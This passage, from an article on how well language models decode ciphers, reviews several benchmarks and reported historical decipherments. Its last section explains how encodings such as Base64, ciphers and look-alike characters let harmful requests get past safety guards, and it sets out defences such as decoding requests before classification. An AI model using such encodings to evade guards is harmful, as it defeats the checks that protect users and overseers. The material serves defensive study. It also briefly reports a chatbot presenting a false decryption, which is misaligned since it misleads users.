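| Bacon | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vigenère | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Playfair | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Bacon's cipher replaces each letter with five symbols drawn from a set of two. Like Morse code and Atbash, it uses a fixed, public table, so a score of zero means the models either could not recall the table or could not apply it.

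In a second round, the prompt included one worked example for each scheme. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66% to 90% on the Caesar shift, but only from 12% to 17% on Atbash. Claude's accuracy hardly changed, and no model exceeded 3% on Vigenère.

Claude scored higher on Atbash here without examples (92%) than in *CipherBank* with three (75%). The content of the texts may explain this, since ordinary sentences are easier to complete from context than records full of names and codes. Consistent with this, exact-match scores were lower on Shakespearean texts than on normal ones, by 0.09 for Claude and 0.16 for GPT-4o.

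The prompts asked for explanations, but Maskey and colleagues limited each response to 1,536 tokens. If a model uses five tokens per letter, working through 300 characters takes about 1,500 tokens and leaves almost no room for the final answer. The limit may have lowered scores for long texts under Vigenère and Bacon, where step-by-step work matters most. It can't be the only reason for the failures, because many of the texts had no more than 100 characters.

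### Measures of partial understanding

Besides exact match and Levenshtein similarity, Maskey and colleagues used BLEU and BERTScore to measure how close each output was to the original. BLEU, which was developed for machine translation, measures how many of the output's words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also appear in the original, and it penalises outputs that are shorter than the original. BERTScore uses a language model's embeddings to compare meaning, so a synonym can still add to the score.

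On the Caesar shift, GPT-4o-mini decoded 41% of texts exactly but scored 0.71 for BLEU and 0.86 for Levenshtein similarity, so it must have recovered most words in many of the texts it got wrong. On Atbash, GPT-4o decoded 12% of texts exactly and scored 0.25 for BLEU and 0.51 for Levenshtein similarity, which suggests it recovered scattered words more than readable sentences.

BERTScore is hard to interpret here. Gemini and the two Mistral models rarely exceeded 5% exact match in any subject area, yet their BERTScores were between 0.80 and 0.83. Since models that recovered almost nothing can score this high, BERTScore can't be used to distinguish understanding from fluent guesswork, although Maskey and colleagues call these scores decent. BLEU is more useful because it stays near zero when decoding fails.

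Each model also had to name the encryption method. GPT-4o and Claude had F1 scores of only 0.43 and 0.37 without examples, and 0.69 and 0.66 with them. Naming a method is a separate skill from decoding it. Claude decoded three of the schemes almost perfectly despite its low score for naming them, and a model may recognise Vigenère without being able to find the keyword.

### Whether a model must have seen the cipher

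Maskey and colleagues conclude that language models decode only methods that occur in their training data and cannot generalise to arbitrary substitutions. The contrast between Morse code and Bacon's cipher supports this, because both have fixed public tables and produce far more tokens than the original text, but only Morse code is common on the internet.

However, their experiment can't establish the general claim. They tested the Caesar cipher only with a shift of three, the best-known one. Trying the same texts with all 25 shifts would have shown whether a model had learned the method or only the table for one shift. They also used no random substitution keys, so they never directly tested arbitrary substitution.

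ParityShift in *CipherBank* is a better test because Li and colleagues invented it. It swaps letters in neighbouring pairs, and a with z, so "Tea is at four." becomes "Udz hr zu gnts." Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 58.21% of these texts exactly, with a Levenshtein similarity of 0.988. The next best models decoded about 13% exactly, and GPT-4o about 1%. Claude's result suggests that models can decode more than what they met in training. But Claude had three worked examples, which show most of the letter pairs directly, and the rule is much simpler than a random permutation.

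The claim is therefore fair for most 2024 models working without examples, but too strong for the best of them with examples. Familiarity with a cipher isn't enough either, since the same models could hardly decode Vigenère, one of the most famous ciphers. A newer model, GPT-5.1, also failed on an unfamiliar substitution in *Rashid* (2026), though the language of the plaintext was unknown to it too.

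### How length affects exact match

A decoder that rarely makes mistakes can still get most long messages wrong. If it gets each character right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that a message of n characters is exactly right is

P(exact) = pⁿ.

In *CipherBank*, Claude decoded an average of 45.14% of texts exactly, and the texts average 134 characters. If errors are independent and equally likely at every character, then p¹³⁴ = 0.4514, where p is the chance of decoding one character correctly. This gives p ≈ 0.994, or about one error in 170 characters. At that rate, Claude would decode 89% of 20-character messages exactly, but only about 17% of 300-character messages.

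This value of p is only an illustration, because the 45% combines ciphers that Claude read well with others it could hardly read. Testing the formula properly requires scores for one cipher at different lengths. Li and colleagues divided their texts into short ones, averaging 70 characters, and long ones, averaging 182. The long texts are 2.58 times as long, so if the formula holds, their score should equal the score for short texts raised to the power of 2.58. The table compares this prediction with the measured scores.

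| Model and cipher | Short texts | Long texts, predicted | Long texts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, Rot13 | 64.35% | 32% | 31.97% |
| o1-mini, Polybius | 65.22% | 33% | 32.65% |
| o1-mini, Atbash | 82.61% | 61% | 57.14% |
| o1, Atbash | 89.57% | 75% | 70.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Polybius | 53.04% | 19% | 37.41% |
| o1, Rot13 | 61.74% | 29% | 58.50% |

The formula works very well for o1-mini and for o1 on Atbash. It fails for the last two rows, where accuracy on long texts was much higher than predicted.

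Even where the formula fits, errors at different characters are not independent. On Rot13, o1-mini's average Levenshtein similarity was 0.976, which corresponds to about 2.4% wrong characters. If those errors were independent, only about 4% of messages of average length would contain none, yet 46% were exact. The errors must therefore cluster, as when a model replaces a whole word with a synonym. In such cases p is best understood as the chance that no new mistake begins at a given character, since one mistake may spoil several characters.

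o1's errors on Rot13 seem to affect entire messages. Its inexact answers had an average similarity of only 0.58, compared with 0.97 on Atbash. A model that picks the wrong rule at the start will get short and long texts wrong alike. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models failed surprisingly often on the easier ciphers, and they suspect that these models overanalyse simple problems.

Letter errors depend on one another in other ways too. A wrong entry in the key or a lost place in a Vigenère keyword causes many errors at once. However, the letters already decoded help the model decode the next ones, and a long message gives it more evidence for choosing the right rule.

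Claude's scores can't be used to test the formula fairly. On Rot13 it matched 86.09% of the short texts and 92.52% of the long ones, but its overall score was 83.21%. An overall score can't be lower than both of the scores it combines, so the figures must come from different runs. Maskey and colleagues likewise found little effect of length for Claude, whose exact-match score was 0.01 lower on texts of about 300 characters than on texts of up to 100. The drop was 0.10 for GPT-4o and 0.19 for GPT-4o-mini.

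### ChatGPT-5 and an unknown key

The benchmarks used ciphers with a fixed rule or a short keyword. *ALICE* includes two conversations in which ChatGPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 chatbot, tried to solve a cryptogram with a random key. The message was "Simplicity saves strength.", which the specialised network decoded with two wrong letters.

In the first conversation, the chatbot said that it could not solve the puzzle immediately and then answered "Understand your limits." This cannot be right, because the ciphertext words have ten, five and eight letters, while the words in the answer have ten, four and six. The letter H also occurs three times in the first ciphertext word, and it would have to stand for n, s and a to produce "understand." In the second conversation, with extended thinking, the chatbot spent almost eight minutes over five replies and gave no answer.

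A 23-letter message is below the unicity distance, so failing to find the exact plaintext would not be a serious failure by itself. The false answer in the first conversation is worse, because checking it against the ciphertext takes only a few seconds. *ALICE* suggests that the chatbot guessed some letters and words and then filled the gaps with familiar text, much as the models in *CipherBank* did with synonyms. Two attempts at one puzzle can't show how often this happens.

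### A Rot13 sentence in April 2026

In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) gave newer chatbots a much easier task. In a 65-character sentence encoded in Rot13, he asked each one whether it could understand the text and, if so, to call him Christopher. He did not name the cipher. OpenAI's Instant 5.2, a DeepSeek model and Google's Gemini 3 Pro all replied with the name. A safety filter paused the chat with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 before the model could answer.

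DeepSeek took 21 seconds to find the answer. In its visible reasoning, it guessed that the cipher was Rot13, converted the letters one at a time, and checked whether they formed words. Instant 5.2 replied in seven seconds, but only with "Yes" and the name, so its reply doesn't prove that it recovered every letter.

These successes show that fast chat models can read Rot13 without a hint, but they don't give a reliable success rate. If three models each had only a 37% chance of success, all three would still pass a test like this about one time in twenty. The result also doesn't clearly improve on 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 83% of longer and more awkward texts in the same cipher.

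### The 1653 cipher that Claude Fable 5.1 solved

*Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026), published by the evaluation company Vals AI on 31 August 2026, reports that Anthropic's model solved a puzzle by the Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart in 44 minutes without human corrections. The puzzle is two lines of 32 numbers each, printed at the end of a book from 1653. People had tried frequency analysis and both simple and homophonic substitution on it without success.

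Those methods could not have worked, because this is a book cipher, which uses a text as its key. The numbers follow a list of 32 petitions in the same book. The first number in each line gives the position of a word in the first petition, the second number gives the position of a word in the second, and so on. The first letters of these words spell a two-line prayer. The first line is "O God uphold King Charls the Second and". The second asks that he become the country's highest ruler and ends in "land".

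In this system, the same number can stand for different letters. In the first line, 5 stands for O, then for N and later for S. The model's achievement was noticing that the number 32 linked the petitions to the cipher. Once it had the rule, it only had to count to decode the text. We therefore learn about a model's ability to find a hidden method, but very little about how accurately it converts letters under an unknown substitution key.

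The solution is probably correct, even though Urquhart left no answer to check it against. English has about 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, so 64 random letters would form sensible English with a probability of roughly 2⁻²⁰⁵. This estimate is rough because the first letters of words are not completely random, but a model could try trillions of wrong rules and still have no realistic chance of producing such a text by luck. The two lines also rhyme and express Urquhart's known royalist views. One position depends on counting the Latin phrase "hinc inde" as a single word.

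Fable 5.1 then applied a similar rule, with pages in place of petitions, to a cipher of 285 numbers in a book that Urquhart published in 1652. It recovered all but nine letters, if every number after position 158 refers to the page before the expected one. That assumption makes the solution less simple, though most of the text reads as a rhyming royalist prayer.

Outside checks have been informal. In mid-September, Grasso (2026) noted in *Dopo 370 anni il Cyphral Distich non è più un mistero* that specialists in historical ciphers had not yet verified the result. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka yüzyılların sırrını 44 dakikada çözdü!* reported an objection that the British Library's copy of the 1653 book doesn't contain the numbers at the stated place. Vals AI had worked from an 1834 edition.

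Readers discussed both problems in the comments under Schneier on Security's *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026). One reader, kjfriedo, wrote that the National Library of Scotland has a 1653 copy that does contain the cipher, so the copies evidently differ. kjfriedo also compared part of the second solution with scans of a 1652 copy in Glasgow. The scans gave the same nine unreadable letters, which suggests that the gap doesn't come from a faulty digital transcription. A full check of all 285 positions was still to be done. In a later comment on the blog, David Oranchak, who makes videos about ciphers, said he had gone through the steps and both solutions appear to be correct. These checks by people outside the company are useful, but blog comments can't replace a published examination.

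It is also unclear how many attempts failed before this one succeeded. Jaff had spent months trying to get other models to solve a historical cipher. He encouraged Fable 5.1 to look for a suitable puzzle, told it to avoid the hardest ones, and let it abandon those it couldn't solve. He is not sure that other leading models would fail on the puzzle it solved.

### A substitution cipher from 1809

A case from late September 2026 is closer to ordinary letter substitution. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* describes how Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a blurred scan of a military letter in a homophonic cipher. The letter contains about 1,300 signs, 155 of them distinct. The model transcribed them, searched the web and found a partial key that a historian had catalogued without connecting it to this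 letter. The key covered 33 of the 155 distinct signs, which made up about a third of the text.

According to Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026), the model then helped build a computer program to find the remaining values. Some signs stood for whole French words. The reported six hours cover only the model's running time, and Church worked on the project over several evenings. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* adds that five signs remain ambiguous because each occurs only once.

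This combines two of the test conditions, since the model had part of the key and could use code. The letter is also long enough to determine what most of the signs mean. If each of the 155 signs could stand for any of 26 letters, the key would contain about 730 bits. Dividing that by English's redundancy of 3.2 bits per letter gives a unicity distance of roughly 230 signs, less than a fifth of the letter's length. This estimate is rough, because French differs somewhat from English and some signs stand for whole words, but the margin is large.

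The solution has better outside support than the one for Urquhart's cipher. Napoleon told his stepson, who had the letter sent, what it should contain, and those instructions survive. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who runs a website on historical ciphers, reviewed the solution and changed the letter's entry from unsolved to solved.

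## Whether models learn a substitution better when it is reversible

Small language models answer questions about disguised text slightly more accurately when the disguise is a fixed one-to-one mapping than when it is random, by an average of about three percentage points in the main study. This difference doesn't prove that the models decoded the text. In a separate test, GPT-5.1 tried to decipher passages in unnamed languages and recovered almost nothing, although every passage was exactly reversible.

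### Learning and recall

A model that works out a cipher from examples in its prompt, as in *CipherBank*, is doing in-context learning. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes this as the inner of two loops. In the outer loop, training on a wide range of tasks adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In the inner loop, the trained model adapts to the examples in a prompt without changing its weights.

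Ordinary tests can't distinguish this kind of learning from recall. If a prompt shows three film reviews labelled positive or negative and asks for the label of a fourth, the model may learn the task from the three examples, but it may also recognise a common exercise from its training data. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) call the first "task learning" and the second "task retrieval". Earlier researchers had tried to separate the two by replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols, but a model could still recognise the task from the readable reviews. Fang and colleagues therefore kept the original labels and disguised the reviews.

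### Three mappings of four words

Suppose a writer may replace only the words tea, soup, hot and cold, and only with one another. A one-to-one mapping could turn tea into cold, soup into hot, hot into tea and cold into soup. The table compares this mapping with two irreversible ones.

| Mapping | "The tea is hot." | "The soup is hot." |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | The cold is tea. | The hot is tea. |
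| New random choice at every occurrence | The soup is cold. | The cold is soup. |
| Fixed, but with shared substitutes | The cold is tea. | The cold is tea. |

In the first row, "cold" always stands for tea and "tea" always stands for hot, so a reader with the key can restore both sentences. In the second row, "cold" stands for hot in one sentence and soup in the other, so no key exists. The third mapping never changes, but it turns both tea and soup into "cold" and both hot and cold into "tea", so a reader can't tell the two sentences apart.

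Fang and colleagues compared the first two mappings, which they call bijective and non-bijective, on tokens instead of whole words. They take the gap in accuracy between them as a measure of task learning. If h is the rule that gives the right answer for a plain text and c is the one-to-one mapping, then a rule g for the disguised text x′ also exists:

g(x′) = h(c⁻¹(x′)).

A model could in principle learn g from enough examples. Random replacement has no c⁻¹, so a model can't learn anything about the replaced tokens from the examples. Both versions replace the same set of tokens and leave the rest readable, so any help from the readable text should be about equal.

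### How large the gap was

In the tests, models classified reviews as positive or negative (SST-2 and Amazon), chose one of four ways to complete a sentence (HellaSwag) and decided which of two things a blank referred to (WinoGrande). The prompts contained no instructions and didn't tell the model that the text was in cipher. Because models handle common tokens better than rare ones, Fang and colleagues swapped tokens only within groups of similar frequency. They also favoured examples that shared replaced tokens with the test question.

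The table shows the gap in percentage points with 20 examples in the prompt. A positive number means higher accuracy under the one-to-one mapping.

| Dataset | Share of vocabulary replaced | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50% | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Amazon | 60% | 7.6 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| HellaSwag | 30% | 2.2 | 9.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| WinoGrande | 10% | 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

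Some of the small gaps are easy to explain. OLMo scored about 26% on HellaSwag under both mappings, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In WinoGrande, the cipher changed only a tenth of the vocabulary, which left less for a model to learn. Fang and colleagues found the widest gaps on the Amazon reviews when they replaced between 40% and 60% of the vocabulary. Above about 70%, the text became too hard under either mapping.

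They report 12 of the 16 gaps as statistically significant, but at least one of these results looks wrong. OLMo's gap on HellaSwag is only 0.2 points, yet its printed p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the mapping had no effect) is 0.000. Over three runs of 1,000 questions, 0.2 points is about six answers. McNemar's test, which they used, can't produce such a small p-value from a net change of six correct answers.

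The direction of the gaps is better evidence than the p-values. Fang and colleagues also tested Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. They measured the gap for the three Llama models on all four datasets with six different numbers of examples, and all 72 gaps were positive. These measurements share questions, so they are not 72 independent tests, but chance alone would very probably have made some negative.

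On the Amazon reviews, the gap for Llama 3.1 8B grew from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 with fifty. On HellaSwag it shrank from 2.5 to 0.8, so more examples don't always widen it. The average gap on Amazon across the six numbers of examples was smaller for the 70B model (4.1 points) than for the 8B model (7.1). The 70B model may still learn the substitution just as well, since it was already more accurate under the random mapping and had less room to improve. All six models date from 2024, and the study included none of the leading chatbots, so it is weak evidence about the frontier models of 2026.

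### What the gap measures

The random mapping is neither consistent nor reversible. The gap therefore shows that models do better when a token always has the same substitute, but not that reversibility itself helps. The third mapping in the four-word example would separate the two effects because it is consistent but irreversible. If models did as well with it as with the one-to-one mapping, the benefit would not come from reversibility. Fang and colleagues did not include such a mapping.

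A consistent substitution can also help a model that decodes nothing. Suppose the task is to label each sentence "drink" or "food", and the examples are "The cold is tea." (drink) and "The hot is tea." (food). A model that has linked the word "cold" with the label "drink" will correctly label "The cold is soup.", which means "The tea is cold.", without working out that "cold" means tea. Something similar may have happened with the reviews, especially because the examples favoured tokens that appeared in the test question.

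HellaSwag allows a different shortcut. In one of its questions, a man sits at a piano, and the correct ending has him playing it. The one-to-one mapping turned "piano" into "titled" in both the question and the correct ending, so a model could favor endings that repeat "titled". One wrong ending also repeats it, but a model could still use the repetition to eliminate the other two. Random replacement usually removes such repetition.

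To look for more direct evidence, Fang and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 8B with the logit lens, a technique that turns a model's state at an intermediate layer into a ranked list of likely next tokens. They replaced 30 common words in the Amazon reviews with 30 others. At the position just before each replaced word, they calculated

rank difference = rank of the original word − rank of its substitute.

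If the original word is 40th on the list and the substitute is 15th, the difference is 25, so the model ranks the substitute as more likely. Under the one-to-one mapping, the difference in the deeper layers rose from negative to positive as the model processed more replaced words, but it showed no trend under the random mapping.

Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was beginning to understand the cipher, though they call the trend weak. Repetition could also explain part of the effect, because language models tend to predict words that have already occurred in the prompt, and only the consistent mapping makes a substitute recur. Checking the ranks at positions where the original word would make no sense could show how much of the effect is due to repetition.

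### Why the result does not carry over to letters

Swapping tokens gives a model familiar tokens with misleading meanings but leaves many of the surrounding words in plain English. Letter substitution instead produces unfamiliar fragments such as "Icx", and often leaves no plain words.

Letter and token substitution differ even more in how much evidence a prompt gives about the key. A message uses at most 26 letters, most of which soon recur, so a few sentences can reveal nearly the whole key. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, most of which never appear in a given prompt.

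Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, measured this difference with models that have no fixed idea of what any symbol means. They gave every symbol a new random embedding in each training text, so that "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" were equivalent inputs. To predict the next symbol well, such a model has to weigh the possible keys:

P(next symbol | text) = Σ P(next symbol | text, π) × P(π | text),

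where the sum runs over all keys π. The first factor is ordinary prediction for someone who knows the key, and the second is how probable each key is given the text so far.

Huang and colleagues gave a model with 150 million parameters English text under a letter substitution, and trained a small second network to read the key from the model's internal state. By the end of passages of about 500 characters, the key it read was 99.6% correct on average. When the symbols were tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 instead of single characters, the model adapted much more slowly. A passage of 512 tokens can contain at most 1.6% of that vocabulary, and many of those tokens occur only once.

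The gaps in *ICL CIPHERS* therefore don't indicate how well a model can learn a letter key. The success with single characters doesn't transfer to chatbots either, because Huang and colleagues trained their model specifically to handle symbols that change, while a chatbot's embeddings are fixed.

### Ten languages in disguise

*Rashid* uses letter substitution to study whether a model can learn a language from materials in its prompt. Tests with real little-known languages are hard to evaluate, because few people can check the answers and the model may have seen some of the language in training, so *Rashid* disguises ten well-documented languages. It shuffles the vowels among themselves and the consonants among themselves, gives the result an invented name and presents it to the model as a newly discovered language. The Spanish sentence "Esta es una frase de ejemplo." becomes "Okjí ok áfí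 plíko yo osoñztó." in a language called Serra. Because the mapping is one-to-one, a program can turn a model's Serra back into Spanish and score it with the usual tools.

Given only a disguised text, GPT-5.1 produced fluent but unrelated English. For example, it turned a disguised French sentence about putting off a job into a remark about a small, dark house. Its translations into English improved as a word list, three translated examples and notes on grammar were added to the prompt. Even with all of these, an automatic grader rated only 11.9% of the translations above the lowest possible score. For translations from English into the disguised languages, the figure was 1%.

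GPT-5.1 learned from the materials, but mostly the meanings of individual words. A word list with nearly complete coverage helped further. In multiple-choice tasks, it did best when it translated the question into English before answering it.

### GPT-5.1's attempt to decipher first

These results would be misleading if the model had deciphered the text without reporting it and recognised the Spanish underneath. *Rashid* therefore includes a separate test on 150 passages, divided equally among Hindi, French, Turkish, Telugu and Polish. The prompt supplied the same word meanings and examples, and told GPT-5.1 to guess the underlying language and the encryption method, decipher the text and then translate it.

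It consistently guessed English for Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French, apart from occasional guesses such as Nepali or German for Hindi. It explained the Indian scripts as English written in foreign letters. It often identified Polish correctly, perhaps because the shuffled text still contains letters such as ł and ą, but it guessed English for Turkish, which also has distinctive letters.

The deciphered texts scored below 5 out of 100 on BLEU in every language, which is close to random. The table rates the final English translations by chrF. This score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the short character sequences in a translation match those in a correct one.

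| Condition | Average chrF |
|---|---|
| Original, undisguised text | 61 |
| Disguised, with help, translated directly | 42 |
| Disguised, with help, deciphered first | 36 |
| Disguised, without help, translated directly | 26 |
| Disguised, without help, deciphered first | 23 |

Asking the model to decipher the text didn't help its translations and may have made them worse. The model often translated the English meanings in the word list back into the language it had guessed, without working on the letters at all.

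### Why an unknown language is harder

A solver who doesn't know the language needs only slightly more ciphertext. If ten languages are equally likely, the choice among them adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits to the key entropy. At about 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, about one more letter of ciphertext makes up for that. Even a thousand equally likely languages would require only about three more letters. The test passages were whole paragraphs, so they probably contained enough text to determine both the language and most of the key.

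The search for the key becomes harder when the solver doesn't know the language. The usual clues from letter frequencies and short words depend on the language, so Turkish, which builds long words from many endings, misleads a solver who assumes English. A program that scores keys by English letter sequences gives the correct key a poor score, because that key turns the text into Turkish. The solver has to repeat the search for each language or identify the language first. The prompt in *Rashid* specified the second approach, in which a wrong guess about the language ruins every later step.

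The prompt still gave GPT-5.1 a way to rule out English as the hidden language. The Serra materials show the kind of word list the model received, and in them "golñífó" means "brother". If the hidden language were English, "golñífó" would have to be "brother" in cipher, but "brother" contains r twice and "golñífó" repeats no letter. Someone who suspected Spanish could match "golñífó" with "hermano" and learn seven letters of the key.

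The unknown language can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.1 also failed on Polish passages after identifying the language correctly. A neural network can do the task, since the seven-language version of ALICE decoded Latin without being told the language, although its training had prepared it for such ciphers. *Rashid* acknowledges that a language model might succeed with suitable training, more text or more specific instructions. It doesn't mention letting GPT-5.1 run code, as GPT-6 Astra later did with the French letter of 1809.

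### Using part of a mapping

Reversibility makes exact recovery possible, but GPT-5.1 did not achieve it. Models can still understand much of a text without restoring it. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most nouns, verbs and other content words with invented ones. They kept the word order, grammatical endings and small words such as "the", and gave the model no key.

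Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered from one such passage the principle that American federal law overrides conflicting state law, but its translation used cigarettes as the example where the original used hearing-aid labels. For a sports article published on the day of the test, the model correctly gave a one-year deal for $12 million but named the wrong team. The text still contained the numbers, but nothing in it identified the team. *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language* (Lupyan and Yang, 2026) also reports that translations of such texts are often close to the original.

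A model's memory of a text can even make up for a mapping that has no inverse. When Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replaced nearly every content word in the first verse of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" with the word BLANK, models still identified the poem. BLANK doesn't show which word it replaced, so any words a model restored came from its memory of the original.

A correct answer is weaker evidence that a model has read the text than a correct translation is. MIT's *Marzyeh research* describes tests in which researchers kept a question's sentence structure but replaced its words, sometimes with random ones. Models including GPT-4 and Llama often still gave the expected answer when the question was nonsense. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Gemma 2 likewise classified 80.8% of the Amazon reviews correctly under the random mapping, presumably from the words that remained readable.

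A better test of decoding would ask for the plaintext itself. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (Korrapati, Mendoza et al., 2025) proposes a task in which a model sees pairs of encrypted and plain words and has to decode a new word. Using random strings of letters as the new words would again rule out help from context. Adding a fixed mapping in which some letters share a substitute would show which letters the model can recover and where it has to guess.

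## Undoing the encoding before the safety check

A developer can help a guard judge disguised text by decoding the text first and giving the guard both versions. A small look-up table can decode look-alike characters. In one test, such a table cut a small classifier's miss rate on disguised texts from 41% to 2%. Encodings that only a language model can undo are harder to defend against, because models often recover the wrong text and guards block more harmless requests.

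### Checking several versions of a request

The defence has four steps:

1. A program stores the request exactly as the user sent it.
2. It produces one or more recovered versions, for instance by replacing look-alikes or undoing a standard encoding.
3. The guard checks the original and every recovered version.
4. If the guard judges any of them harmful, the program blocks the request. Otherwise the model receives the original.

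Write G(x) = 1 if the guard judges the text x harmful and 0 if not, and let r₁ to rₖ be the recovery methods. The rule is then

block(x) = max(G(x), G(r₁(x)), …, G(rₖ(x))).

For "Whd lv dw irxu." the guard would check both the ciphertext and the decoded text, "Tea is at four." Both are harmless, so the model would receive the ciphertext. The guard checks the ciphertext too because decoding can go wrong or remove something the guard would have recognised.

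Each additional version the guard checks increases the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent. If it checked all 25 alphabet shifts along with the original, it would block 1 − 0.99²⁶ ≈ 23% of harmless requests. A better method is to choose the shift whose letter sequences look most like English and check only that one along with the original. The program can also skip any version identical to the original, so most plain English requests need no second check.

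### Tables, search programs and models

The kind of encoding determines what can undo it.

| Disguise | What can recover the text | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes in English text | A table of characters | Look-alikes missing from the table |
| Atbash, Rot13, Morse code, Base64 | A short program for each | Encodings that nobody has written a program for |
| Unknown letter key, long message | A key search or a network such as ALICE | Several possible readings below about 30 letters |
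| Short or ambiguous text, unfamiliar rules | A language model | Plausible but wrong recoveries |

Base64 is a standard way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. It splits every three bytes into four six-bit pieces and replaces each piece with a character from a public table of 64, so "Tea" becomes "VGVh". A program can reverse this exactly. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a guard that searches each request for Base64, decodes it and marks the result as decoded before classifying the request. Without this step, encoded requests look much like harmless ones to its classifier.

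The evidence for look-alike tables comes mainly from tests of programs that try to detect machine-written text. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested one built on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. It recognised all the unaltered machine-written samples but missed 41% of them once they contained look-alikes. Applying NFKC made no difference because it doesn't change Cyrillic letters. Using a table of common look-alikes reduced the share missed to 2%. These results are weak evidence about large guards, since they come from one small English classifier that wasn't designed to judge harm. The classifier also wrongly labelled 76% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written.

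A table of look-alike characters can help a classifier even when it doesn't restore the exact text. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, cleaned disguised documents using a table of 47 look-alike pairs, among other steps, then ran nine detectors of machine-written text on them. Their cleaning exactly restored only 31% of the documents with look-alikes, but the detectors caught 86% to 104% as many machine-written texts as they had before the disguise.

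Using Unicode's full confusables list raised the share of look-alikes replaced from 62% to 98% but did not restore detection. It also caused four of the nine detectors to wrongly flag human writing more often. A likely reason is that the full list also changes ordinary English letters, which is why skeletons are better suited to comparing text than to decoding it.

A table that is too small can instead let disguised messages go undetected. In *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025), a study of fraudulent business emails, one classifier caught 93% of disguised messages with a full look-alike table and 51% with an empty one. A second classifier, based on word counts, caught about 99% either way. Developers therefore need to measure how much a table helps their own guard.

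### Three probabilities with invented numbers

The table applies the earlier formula for the probability of harm to four systems. All the percentages are invented.

| System | Guard misses the request | Model recovers it, given missed | Answer is usable, given both | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, guard checks the original | 90% | 5% | 20% | 0.9% |
| Stronger model, same guard | 90% | 80% | 20% | 14.4% |
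| Stronger model, guard also checks a version from a separate decoder | 10% | 80% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Stronger model, which also decodes for the guard | 10% | 30% | 20% | 0.6% |

The guard is the same in the first two rows, but the risk rises sixteenfold from the first to the second because the model has learned to read the encoding. The last two rows differ because the guard misses different requests in each. When the model does the decoding, the guard mostly misses requests that the model could not decode, and the model is also less likely to understand those requests when it answers.

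Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, measured how often small models fail to understand disguised requests. The study tested five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests, in plain English and in six altered forms. An automatic judge separated safe answers from misunderstandings.

| Form of the request | Misunderstood | Harmful answer |
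|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 0.3% | 22.9% |
| Look-alikes, with an emoji | 6.3% | 16.9% |
| Digits and symbols for letters, with emoji | 36.5% | 2.4% |
| Base64, with emoji | 65.6% | 0.1% |

Of the 343 requests that had received a harmful answer in plain English, the models misunderstood 299 when they were encoded in Base64 and responded safely to only 34. Counting only harmful answers would therefore make the models look safest with Base64. One model, Mistral 7B, gave 85% of all the harmful answers, so the averages mostly describe that model. The test also had no harmless requests for comparison.

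The third probability may be low because a disguise can make the model's answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this safely by training models to refuse harmless subjects such as maths, getting past the refusal and marking the answers. Accuracy fell by up to 92%. However, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the loss varied greatly between methods when Claude Opus 4 was tested on difficult science questions. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 methods, including encodings, and reaches the conclusion in its title. Developers should therefore not count on a disguise to make the answer useless.

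### When the guard reads less than the model

A guard that can decode fewer encodings than the model may let through requests that the model can decode. A better model widens this gap if the guard stays the same, but a developer can also use that model to decode requests for the guard, or to train a guard that can decode more of them.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that language models can exist for which no filter using much less computing power than the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It doesn't prove that every model is like this. Ordinary letter substitutions don't pose this difficulty, since a small program can solve them when the message is long enough.

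A developer with access to the model's internal state can also avoid the gap with a probe, a small classifier that works on the numbers inside the model instead of on the text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested one on Llama 3.1 with five character ciphers, including a substitution cipher. After the researchers trained the model to read the ciphers, the unchanged probe reached an AUROC of up to 98.85%. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one. The probe doesn't need to decode the text because it uses what the model has already recovered. A company that only rents access to a model usually can't install a probe.

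*Constitutional Classifiers++* points out that a guard that sees only the answer can't interpret an encoding if the rule for reading it appears only in the request. Showing the guard the request as well fixes this particular problem.

### Eleven disguises and five guards

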